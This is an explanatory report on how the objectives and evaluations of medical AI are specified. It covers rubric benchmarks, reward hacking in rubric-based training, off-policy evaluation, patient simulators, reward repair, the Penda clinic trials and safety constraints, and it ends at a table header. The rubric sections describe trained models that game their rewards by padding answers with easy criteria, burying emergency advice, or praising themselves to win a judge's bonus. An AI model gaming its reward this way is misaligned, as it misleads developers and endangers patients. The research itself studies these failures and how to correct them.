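A general health care AI also gives advice in words, which may have no dose to compare and no recorded outcome. Developers increasingly judge this advice with rubrics. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. For its 5,000 conversations, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote more than 48,000 criteria, with a separate set for each conversation. Each criterion adds up to 10 points for something a good answer should include or subtracts up to 10 for something harmful. A language model checks the answer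 against each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria for behaviour that matters in many conversations, such as stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. Physicians judged whether a large set of answers met these criteria, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports how far they agreed, on a scale where perfect agreement is 1 and guessing scores about 0.5. The average physician scored 0.65 against other physicians. Agreement was highest on tasks with health data, at 0.74, and lowest on how detailed an answer to a complex question should be, at 0.57. This is modest agreement for criteria that physicians had chosen together, and some of the disagreement probably reflects the differences in values that also appear when physicians face ethical dilemmas.

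In April 2026 OpenAI researchers released HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench for professional use that tests models on real chats with clinicians. OpenAI's newer evaluations also take points off for longer answers, which matters when developers use a rubric as a reward.

### A higher score and a worse answer

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports what happened when researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to maximize its score on medical rubrics. The training rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection that language models had generated, with about 30 criteria for a typical medical question. The reward was a weighted sum,

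$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

limited to between 0 and 1, where *s* is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it does not, and *w* is the criterion's weight.

The researchers scored the trained model on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on the criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, so reporting coverage alone would have hidden the decline.

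The answers also became nearly four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Under one criterion, the answer should not distract the parent by burying advice about emergency care in too much text. Under the other, it should either ask for the facts that determine how urgent the fever is or explain what to do in each likely situation.

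A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did the scoring, and no clinicians rated the trained model's answers. On the earlier physician judgements, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 against the physicians' 0.65, but only 0.45 on complex questions. Appropriateness fell under all three judges, but the size of the fall varied widely. It was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 19 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, and only 8.2 with a model from the same family as the one that supplied the training reward. When the judges compared pairs of answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 66% of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

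### Why cheap criteria pay for a missed decision

Suppose a rubric for a newborn's fever gives 10 points for telling the parent to get emergency care and 3 points for each of ten easier items, such as mentioning fluids or explaining how to take a temperature. An answer with the emergency advice and four of the easier items gets 22 points out of 40. An answer with all ten easier items but no emergency advice gets 30, even though the first answer would be much better for the parent.

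The easy points are also easier to learn. Recognizing an emergency takes clinical reasoning, which a small model doesn't do reliably. If training raises how often it gives the emergency advice from 50% to 60% of cases, its average score rises by one point. The model can learn to mention fluids without understanding anything about the baby, and doing so every time instead of one time in ten raises its average score by 2.7 points.

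The researchers tested this explanation before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how each edit changed the reward, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Edit to the answer | Summed criteria | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
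| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Naming one extra item raised the summed reward far more than deleting the most important advice lowered it. Deleting that advice changed the reward about as little as rewording the answer did.

Increasing the weights on important criteria did not solve the problem. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests, but the appropriateness score ended at 25.3, slightly lower than before. A larger weight increases the reward for the right decision, but the easy points remain available and the decision is no easier to learn.

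Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but didn't help much either, leaving appropriateness at 27.1. This suggests that a length penalty alone, like the one in OpenAI's newer evaluations, would not fix a reward that adds up separate criteria.

### Making criteria hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a method called ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The reward becomes

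$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

where W is the total weight of group *k*, and *q* is 1 if the answer complies with a criterion and 0 if it doesn't. One zero makes the whole product zero.

In the fever example, suppose the emergency advice and two easy items form a group worth 16 points. Always including one of the easy items then gains 16 points multiplied by the chance that the answer also contains the rest of the group. If the other easy item is always there but the emergency advice appears only 10% of the time, the gain is 1.6 points, about half of the 3 points it would be under the sum. If the emergency advice appears 90% of the time, the gain is 14.4 points. The model therefore gains most from adding an item when its answers already usually contain the rest of the group.

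ProRubric also uses a language model to rewrite each group as a short description that ends with a condition for failing the answer, such as delaying urgent care.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Summed criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
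| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that adding them up caused part of the loss. But ProRubric did no better than the much simpler method of asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one overall score. All the trained models in the table were also far less appropriate than the untrained one. The researchers point out that the untrained model's cautious answers failed most of the specific requirements, so its high appropriateness doesn't mean it was good overall.

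A high score in one group can still make up for a low score in another. One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned the question's 32 criteria into four groups, with 59 points for recognizing the emergency, 118 for the possible causes, 36 for the expected tests and 20 for clear language. An answer that never says to go to hospital can therefore earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75%.

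Requiring every criterion to be met can also penalize a small omission too heavily. In the same example, advice to go to hospital at once fails the whole emergency group if it omits the instruction not to eat or drink. It then gets the same credit for that group as advice to wait a week.

### Weak judges, missing criteria or addition

Other 2026 studies found similar reward hacking but explained it differently. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak judge and a strong one, and checked both judges against a panel of three leading language models. Of the medical criteria newly credited by the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge might accept an answer that met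 only half of a two-part criterion, or one that mentioned the right subject without making the required claim.

But a better judge didn't solve the problem. Even after training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 86% of medical questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to missing criteria. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. Rubric writers can easily list what an answer should include, but they can't list every way it could be wrong. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the researchers didn't train a model on rubrics with the missing criteria added.

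Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, agree that the rewards measure only how much an answer covers. Their reward, called FORK, splits an answer into sentences and calculates *precision*, the share that are both correct and necessary. It then combines precision with coverage so that neither can make up for a very low value of the other. With equal weights, an answer with a coverage of 0.8 and a precision of 0.4 scores

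$$\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 + 0.4} = 0.53$$

and cutting half its sentences could raise the score to 0.75 if precision rose to 0.8 and coverage fell only to 0.7.

On HealthBench questions, GPT-5.4 preferred the FORK-trained model to the untrained one 74.1% of the time, compared with 22.1% for a model trained on coverage alone. The improvement is large, but the judge was again a language model. FORK decides whether a sentence is necessary by matching it to the rubric, so it would count a warning about a drug interaction as padding if the rubric's writer had forgotten to include it. It also still calculates coverage as a weighted sum, so it discourages padding more directly than it discourages leaving out a critical decision.

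Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges known biases to study their effects. In one test, the judge added a bonus whenever an answer praised itself. Training without the bonus raised a small model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with it lowered the score to 36.1. A bonus for a particular writing format caused no reward hacking on the medical questions, possibly because the model used that format too rarely for training to reinforce it. Because the biases were added deliberately, these experiments can't measure how often biased judges cause reward hacking in practice.

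These explanations are compatible, and some of the best evidence for combining them comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the study that attributes the loss to summing the criteria. It also tested adding a single criterion to the summed rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the original criteria did. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1, so the two remedies together recovered about 60% of the loss. The new criterion nearly matches the physicians' criteria, so some of its benefit may come from training the model on what the test measures.

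The most appropriate answers came from a model trained without a reward. The researchers fine-tuned it on example answers, each the best of six according to a rubric. Its appropriateness was 66.3, well above the untrained model's 54.1, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. However, it lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, and its answers may have improved because the examples were better than anything the small model could write. Still, choosing the best of six answers optimizes for a rubric's score much less strongly than hundreds of rounds of training do, so a flawed rubric may be safer for selecting examples than as a reward.

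## Checking and revising an objective without experimenting on patients

Developers rarely write a good reward at the first attempt, so they usually train a system on a draft, watch what the system does, and edit the reward to correct any unwanted behavior. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes this cycle as slow and dependent on technical expertise that many specialists in other fields lack. The cycle still works tolerably for video games, because a racing program that circles endlessly to collect points harms nobody.

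In medicine, it is hard to check an objective by watching a system pursue it. A hospital can't give two litres of fluid to patients with weak hearts to find out whether a reward based on blood pressure is flawed. Old records can't replace such an experiment, because they show only how each patient fared under the care she received. Developers can try to estimate how patients would have fared under other care, test the system's policy on simulated patients, or let the system advise clinicians who are free to ignore it.

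### Estimating results from old records

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records of care given under one policy to estimate how a different policy would perform. The simplest approach is to find patients whose doctors did what the new policy recommends and see how those patients fared. If doctors gave the recommended dose to only one in four patients in a certain condition, each patient who got it has to count as four in the estimate.

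*Importance weighting* applies this idea to every step of care. Patient *i* gets a weight, and the estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' returns, G:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here π is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action, and μ is the probability that doctors would choose it.

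Suppose care has 10 steps, the policy recommends a single action at each step, and doctors choose that action half the time. The chance that a record follows the policy throughout is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024, so about 10 of 10,000 records will match. Each matching record has a weight of 1,024, and the other 9,990 have a weight of zero. If eight of the 10 matching patients survived, the estimated survival rate is 80%, but one more death would have made it 70%.

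Longer stays make this much worse. With 14 steps, about the average in the AI Clinician's data, the expected number of matching records is 0.6. But if doctors already choose the recommended action 90% of the time, about 3,500 of the 10,000 records match over 10 steps. So the more a policy would change care, the less evidence there is for evaluating it.

Researchers report the shortage as an *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Ten patients with equal weights give an effective sample size of 10. Three patients with weights of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because the first patient's data largely determines the result.

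Another method fits a model of how patients respond to treatment and uses it to predict the new policy's results. This method uses every record, but its predictions are based on little data when the policy chooses treatments that doctors rarely gave. *Doubly robust* estimates combine the two methods by correcting the model's prediction with the weighted records. If the model predicts 80% survival, but survival among the weighted patients was five percentage points lower than it predicted for them, the estimate becomes 75%.

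*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends reporting at least two kinds of estimate where possible. Disagreement between the estimates is a warning sign, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they can share the same false assumption.

### What the doctor saw and the record left out

The assumption most likely to be false is that the record contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Missing factors cause *confounding*. For example, sicker patients get more treatment, often because of something a doctor noticed at the bedside and never wrote down.

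Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but half of them look very ill. A drug lowers the risk of death in both groups, and doctors mostly give it to the patients who look worse. The figures are invented:

| | Number given the drug | Deaths with the drug | Number not given it | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks very ill | 400 | 35% | 100 | 40% |
| Does not look very ill | 100 | 8% | 400 | 10% |
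| Everyone | 500 | 29.6% | 500 | 16% |

A system with access only to the last row would conclude that the drug nearly doubles the risk of death. Importance weighting can't correct this. Doctors gave the drug to half of the patients with this record, so every weight is 2 and the comparison stays the same. A million more records would give the same wrong answer more precisely. A developer who saw the resulting policy withhold the drug might wrongly blame the reward and edit it.

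In 2019 Omer Gottesman and colleagues published guidelines for reinforcement learning in health care, meant to catch such problems early. As Zhao describes the guidelines, researchers should justify their choice of states, actions, time steps and outcomes on clinical grounds before comparing algorithms. Zhao also cites them to argue that researchers should establish what the records can support before optimizing a policy, rather than mention it afterwards as a limitation.

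Published claims of benefit have often depended on patient records alone. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, reviewed 21 papers. One described a program that used the records of 5,565 patients with sepsis to choose hourly blood glucose targets. Its developers estimated that 90-day mortality would fall from 31% to 24.7% if doctors kept glucose within the recommended range. They simulated patients based on how often real patients had moved from one condition to another, then used more records to convert the program's scores into death rates. But glucose may be harder to control in sicker patients. If so, mortality was low at the recommended levels partly because the patients who reached them were less sick. Liu and colleagues concluded that such systems still needed validation in real clinical settings.

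### Patients who respond too well

A simulator lets a developer see a policy's mistakes without harming anyone, provided the simulated patients respond as real ones would. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* (Liventsev, Härmä and Petković, 2021) describes a sepsis simulator, GYMIC, whose patients did not respond as real ones would. GYMIC, a neural network trained on hospital records, predicts a patient's next condition, described by 46 measurements, after any of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor.

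Some treatments appeared only a few times in the records, and every patient who got them recovered. So these treatments guarantee recovery in GYMIC, even though they are risky and could be very harmful in real life.

A system trained in GYMIC could learn to give them to everybody. The simulator's reward included points for organ failure and lactate, which have their own faults, but a perfect reward for survival would have led to the same behaviour because the simulated patients did survive. The error was in the model of the patient, so changing the objective could at most hide it.

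GYMIC's developers proposed an edit of this kind, a penalty for high doses. Liventsev and colleagues regard the penalty as a bias towards existing practice, but a necessary one given the simulator's other problems. If someone later corrects the patient model but leaves the penalty in place, the penalty will discourage high doses for the patients who need them.

Simulators for teaching can have the opposite fault. Virtu-ALS, which trains students in emergency care, treats any action that departs from the standard protocol as a mistake and does not carry it out. A policy that improved on the protocol would therefore score badly. Liventsev and colleagues suggest using such simulators to compare learning algorithms, since the right answer is known in advance, but not to discover treatments.

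### Finding out what is at fault

When a policy does something alarming, the cause may be the reward, the records or the patient model. A developer can narrow it down by changing one of them at a time and retraining.

The choice between two litres of fluid and half a litre shows how this works for the reward. The scores below use the earlier invented figures for the woman with low blood pressure. They combine her chance of reaching her blood pressure target with her chance of survival, using different weights.

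| Weight on blood pressure | Two litres | Half a litre | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.810 | Half a litre |
| 0.1 | 0.743 | 0.781 | Half a litre |
| 0.2 | 0.736 | 0.752 | Half a litre |
| 0.3 | 0.729 | 0.723 | Two litres |
| 0.4 | 0.722 | 0.694 | Two litres |

The choice switches at a weight of about 0.27, as in the earlier calculation. If reasonable doctors would accept any weight from 0 to 0.4, the facts don't settle the choice, and somebody has to defend a particular weight. If they would accept only weights below 0.1, the choice is the same at every acceptable weight, and the developer can turn to the data.

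The same test can also hold the weight fixed and vary the survival estimate. At a weight of 0.2, the choice changes if the survival estimate for half a litre is just over two percentage points too high. At a weight of 0, it changes only if the estimate is more than six points too high. A policy can therefore be sensitive to both the objective and the data, and its sensitivity to each depends on the other.

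A policy that stays the same when the reward changes can also be informative. Raising GYMIC's reward for survival from 15 to 100 would probably leave the same rare treatments ranked highest. If a clinically absurd policy persists under every sensible reward, the problem is probably in the records or the patient model.

This test is seriously limited because it varies only what the designer thought to include. Neither outcome in the table includes kidney damage, so changing the weights could not reveal that two litres causes it.

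Zhao argues that sensitivity to the reward should be "a primary analysis". On this view, if small changes to the reward produce very different policies, the study has found a problem with its specification and hasn't identified a best policy. Zhao wants researchers to list every component of the reward and who chose it, vary the important weights or the time horizon, and state the conditions under which the policy stops being acceptable. For the woman, "half a litre if blood pressure counts for less than 27%" would be a more useful result than "half a litre".

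These tests belong to the fourth of six levels of evidence, which Zhao calls a ladder. The right-hand column applies each level to a policy for giving fluid.

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem match clinical reality? | Check that patients received the doses in the record |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Count similar patients who got less fluid |
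| Estimation | Does the policy seem to improve outcomes? | Compare several estimates and their effective sample sizes |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Vary the weights, the hospital and the assumed confounding |
| Prospective study | Does it help in practice? | Run a trial in which doctors see the advice |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Recheck after staff, patients or guidelines change |

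Zhao finds that most studies in the field use past records and that few policies have reached a prospective study. The ladder is one reviewer's proposal, and nobody has shown that following it produces better systems. But it helps prevent the common mistake of presenting a high score at the third level as an improvement in care.

### Repairing a reward

If the reward does turn out to be at fault, starting again would throw away whatever the designer got right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes keeping the flawed reward and learning a correction, *g*, to add to it:

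$$\hat r(s, a, s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

The correction depends on the patient's condition, the action and the condition that follows. The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward. In the first round, the correction is zero.
2. Run this policy and a safe reference policy, such as an imitation of ordinary care.
3. Pair a course of care from one with a course from the other, and ask a person which is better.
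4. Adjust the correction so that the repaired reward agrees with these preferences, then train again.

Comparing the new policy with a reference draws attention to where the new policy has gone wrong. Suppose a reward for saving money gives 10 points to a course of care that withholds insulin and 8 to ordinary care. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these scores imply only a 12% chance that a judge would prefer ordinary care. If the judge prefers ordinary care, the correction could add 3 points to it or subtract 3 from withholding insulin. Either change would raise the implied chance to 73%.

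The method favours subtracting points over adding them, because adding points to ordinary care would give credit to everything in it, including its mistakes. When the researchers used a standard learning rule without this preference, the repaired reward started to favour poor actions by the reference policy. The method is also designed to leave the reward unchanged wherever it already ranks a pair correctly.

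The researchers tested it on the simulated insulin task, with a reward that prioritized saving money. Each course of treatment lasted 20 simulated days, and the reference policy imitated a handful of examples from a conventional insulin controller. The repaired reward led to better health scores than the reference policy did. The method also matched or beat every alternative tested, including learning a reward entirely from preferences and penalizing departures from the reference policy.

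However, a program rather than a doctor or patient made the comparisons, using the true reward with some random error. The experiment therefore assumed a judge who knows the right objective and makes only random mistakes, while a real doctor might share a blind spot with the designer. The researchers tested noisier judgements only in a toy gardening task, where performance fell when more noise reduced a judge's accuracy on a typical pair from 90% to 75%.

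When the researchers trained on the repaired insulin reward for much longer than they had during the repair, the policy eventually got worse. A correction learned from one policy's mistakes may not cover the mistakes a more strongly optimized policy makes. The researchers advise training for no longer than during the repair, which limits how far a developer can improve the system without collecting more comparisons.

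The method automates revisions to the objective, but somebody still has to run the flawed policy to produce courses of care to compare. That is harmless for a simulated patient with diabetes, whose responses follow equations that clinical experts developed and checked against data from 32 people. For sepsis, GYMIC's miracle treatments would look like good care to a judge, so the repair would leave them in place.

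### A sepsis policy and two patients' worth of evidence

Developers of sepsis policies therefore still depend heavily on records. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model's treatment advice easier to evaluate from records. They trained a small model to imitate doctors' choices among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. At each step, the system draws eight suggestions from this model. A second model, trained on which patients survived, picks the suggestion with the highest estimated value, preferring those on which its two estimates roughly agree.

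This system gives an exact probability for each dose, which ordinary free-text advice does not, so the researchers could calculate importance weights and score it on 500 patients held out of training. Survival counted as +1 and death as −1, with a small discount for time. The doubly robust estimate was 0.881 for the system and 0.667 for the doctors, a difference of 0.214 with a 95% range from 0.091 to 0.300. An estimate from a fitted model alone also favoured the system, by 0.685 to 0.567.

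The effective sample size for the system was 1.9 out of 500. One patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight. The researchers had to cap the weights on 47% of the steps because the system's choices differed so much from doctors' usual choices.

The size of the gain is another reason for doubt. If we ignore the discount, a gain of 0.214 on this scale would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, in a group where only 15 per 100 died. Pei and colleagues state that their figures are not estimates of changes in mortality.

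Other results in the study show how unstable the method was. A policy that only imitated doctors scored −0.108, far below the doctors' own score, with a range from −0.367 to 1.411. A version of the system that ignored the disagreement between estimates scored 1.022, although a policy that saved every patient could score at most 1. A policy of random doses scored −1.498, which is lower than the score for a policy under which every patient died.

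At a second hospital, in Beijing, the estimated gain was only 0.058, and the range of −0.043 to 0.172 included zero. The researchers blended each policy with the local doctors' behaviour to limit the weights, and they evaluated vasopressors alone. That probably makes the Beijing estimate more trustworthy, but it applies to a policy closer to ordinary care.

The system also writes a reason for each recommendation after it has chosen the dose. Pei and colleagues chose this order so that a fluent explanation could not influence the treatment. The order also means a doctor can't use the explanation to check the objective, because the text describes the patient's condition and not the calculation that picked the dose.

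### Trials in working clinics

Clinics can run the original cycle of watching and editing fairly safely if the system only advises. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, did this with AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the work of clinical officers. These clinicians have three years of training and an internship, and treat patients without a doctor present. AI Consult reads their notes during the visit and shows green for no concern, yellow for optional advice, or red for a warning they must acknowledge before continuing.

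The system's objective is mostly a set of written instructions and examples that define each colour. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda revised them. In early tests, the system gave red warnings whenever parts of a patient's history were missing. The warnings weren't unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too drastic a change in how the clinics worked, and clinicians may begin to ignore a system that interrupts too often. Penda relaxed the standard for histories and kept red warnings for missing vital signs. Penda could set this threshold by observation because a bad choice at this stage mainly wasted clinicians' time.

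Korom and colleagues then compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of that group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff of Penda and OpenAI ran the study.

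A randomized trial followed at 16 Penda clinics. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) calls it one of the first of its kind in the world. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report that they randomized 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

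| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio, with the tool versus without | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| Treatment started for newly found high blood pressure | 0.68 | 0.37 to 1.23 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |

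An odds ratio above 1 favours the tool in the first four rows, and one below 1 favours it in the last. The tool's group had slightly more treatment failures, yet the adjusted odds ratio was below 1. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and clinicians, and the groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the tool's group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. If failures were more common at some clinics, the raw percentages would be misleading, as in the example of the very ill patients.

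The trial therefore does not show whether patients did better. The estimated effect on the odds of treatment failure ranges from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Failure was also so rare that a modest benefit would be hard to detect. Reliably detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would require nearly 11,000 patients in each group, even in a trial that randomized patients individually.

Better notes are weaker evidence than they appear. AI Consult checks the notes and points out what is wrong or missing, so higher expert ratings of those notes are close to what the tool was built to produce. In the earlier study, among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, and it may be, but clinicians could also have learned to write notes that avoid warnings. In the trial, more specific measures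 of care, such as antibiotic use, did not clearly improve, though some involved few patients.

Clinicians also didn't fully follow much of the advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red warnings. The experts rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's decision to follow the advice or not was justified in 28.4% of the cases. The trial tested the system together with the people using it, so a better objective might have made little difference if clinicians didn't act on the warnings.

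Reviewers attributed none of the hospital admissions or deaths to the tool, which is encouraging, but serious harm was too rare for the trial to compare its frequency precisely.

The choice of outcome may also have hidden some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinician listened to an infant's chest after an alert from AI Consult and heard a sign of a heart defect. She said she would otherwise have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. A child with an undiagnosed heart defect could easily seem well after 14 days, so finding the defect might not have counted as a success in the trial.

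A trial also tests only one version of a system. Penda designed AI Consult so that GPT-4o could be replaced with another model, and newer models were available long before the results appeared in June 2026. A new model, or a different threshold for red warnings, creates a policy that the trial did not test. After such a change, Zhao recommends monitoring outcomes, recommended actions and how often clinicians override them. If these change materially, the options are to review the system, return to the older version or run a new prospective study. Penda could review another 1,000 warnings after each change much more easily than it could enrol another 9,691 patients. Such a review could catch dangerous advice, but it would not establish that patients were doing better.

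## Limiting what the objective may trade away

Developers who can't write a complete objective, or fully check the one they have, could forbid the worst actions, let the system optimize something simple within those limits, and leave the remaining decisions to a clinician. Medicine already works partly this way, since hospitals keep lists of drugs that doctors must not combine but have no formula for good care. This approach could make a system safe without a complete objective, but only if designers can write limits that work and the clinician decides well.

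### Penalties and constraints

Suppose a drug is contraindicated for a patient, meaning that something about her makes it unsafe. A designer could subtract 5 points from the system's score for prescribing it. If the drug would do her 2 points of good but the system estimates 6, the score is 6 − 5 = +1, and the system prescribes the drug. A *constraint* removes the drug from her options, so the system can't prescribe it however much it overestimates the benefit.

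A penalty of 20 would prevent this prescription but not one with an estimated benefit of 21. Large overestimates are also more common among the chosen options than among all options, because the system picks whatever has the highest estimate.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should use constraints for requirements that are not negotiable and keep penalties for preferences. Their paper is about machine learning in general, but its arguments carry over to medicine. One is that the right penalty may not exist. Suppose a drug comes in two doses and a designer wants the most benefit with no more than 5 points of harm:

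| Dose | Benefit | Harm | Score at 0.9 per point of harm | Score at 1.1 per point of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 4 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| High | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The medium dose is the right answer, but no penalty on harm makes the system choose it. The system gives the high dose if the penalty is below 1 point per point of harm, and nothing if it is above 1.

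Even where a suitable penalty exists, finding it often takes trial and error, and each trial requires retraining the model. Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalties weaken accountability. A developer who lowers a penalty from 5 to 4 has relaxed a safety requirement, but the change looks like routine tuning. By contrast, if the developer raises a limit from two serious bleeds per 100 patients to three, a hospital or regulator can see the change and contest it.

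The constrained form of the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where J_R is the policy's expected return, J_C is its expected harm and *d* is the limit. A common way to train on it is to maximize J_R − λ(J_C − d) and adjust λ after each round:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,[J_C(\pi) - d]\big)$$

If the limit is two bleeds per 100 patients and the current policy causes five, λ rises. If the policy causes one, λ falls. So λ is still a penalty, but training sets its size, and the designer only has to choose the limit. (η controls how fast λ moves.)

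Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed penalties with an adjustable one on a small classification task that required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class. None of the 20 fixed penalties they tried came within a percentage point of that target, though they note that a finer search might have found one that worked. The adjustable penalty came within a percentage point for 15 of 20 values of η, with 84% accuracy. Among the fixed penalties that met the requirement, the one closest to the target had 74% accuracy.

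They also acknowledge that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and break it on new cases. A further problem in medicine is that J_C is an estimate. A system that underestimates how often a drug causes bleeding will appear to stay within the limit while harming more patients than the limit allows. The contraindicated drug was easier to block because the rule depended on a fact in the patient's record rather than a prediction.

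### How a limit on average harm admits a catastrophe

Suppose one drug makes every patient slightly nauseous, which counts as 0.4 points of harm per patient. Another is harmless to nearly everyone, but 10 in every 10,000 patients have an enzyme deficiency, and the drug kills four of those ten. If a death counts as 1,000 points, the second drug's average harm is 4 × 1,000 / 10,000, which is also 0.4. A limit of 0.5 on average harm allows both drugs.

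A designer can instead limit the average harm among the worst-affected 1% of patients. That average is still 0.4 for the first drug but 40 for the second. Setting a separate limit for each kind of patient is even better, because it would withhold the second drug only from people with the deficiency.

But somebody has to know that the deficiency matters, or have enough data to notice. If none of *n* patients has died, the true death rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 4 in 10,000 therefore takes about 7,500 patients without a death. Developers can easily write a limit on rare catastrophes, but they may not be able to show that a system meets it.

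### Removing actions before optimizing

Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023), in *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, used organ failure scores and lactate to limit which treatments a sepsis policy could consider, but not to choose among them. Their system first learned how each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses affected survival, organ failure and lactate, and kept these estimates separate. For each patient state, it drew many random sets of weights for these outcomes, picked an action under each set, and discarded the actions it never picked. It then optimized 90-day survival alone, using only the remaining actions.

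Pruning reduces the damage that badly chosen weights can do. In a simple sepsis simulator, Shirali and colleagues also trained an ordinary system, without pruning, on survival and vital signs together. Raising the weight on vital signs from 0.1 to 1 lowered its score from 2 to −8 (higher is better), which was worse than the score from training on survival alone. The pruned system's score stayed stable as the weights changed.

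The results from real records are less clear. On a scale where survival is +100 and death is −100, the best pruned policy had an estimated value of 66, compared with 51.9 for the doctors and 35 for the best policy trained the same way without pruning. The standard errors were about 20, so the pruned policy may be no better than the doctors.

| Pruning | Actions left, out of 25 | How often the doctor's own choice was among them |
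|---|---|---|
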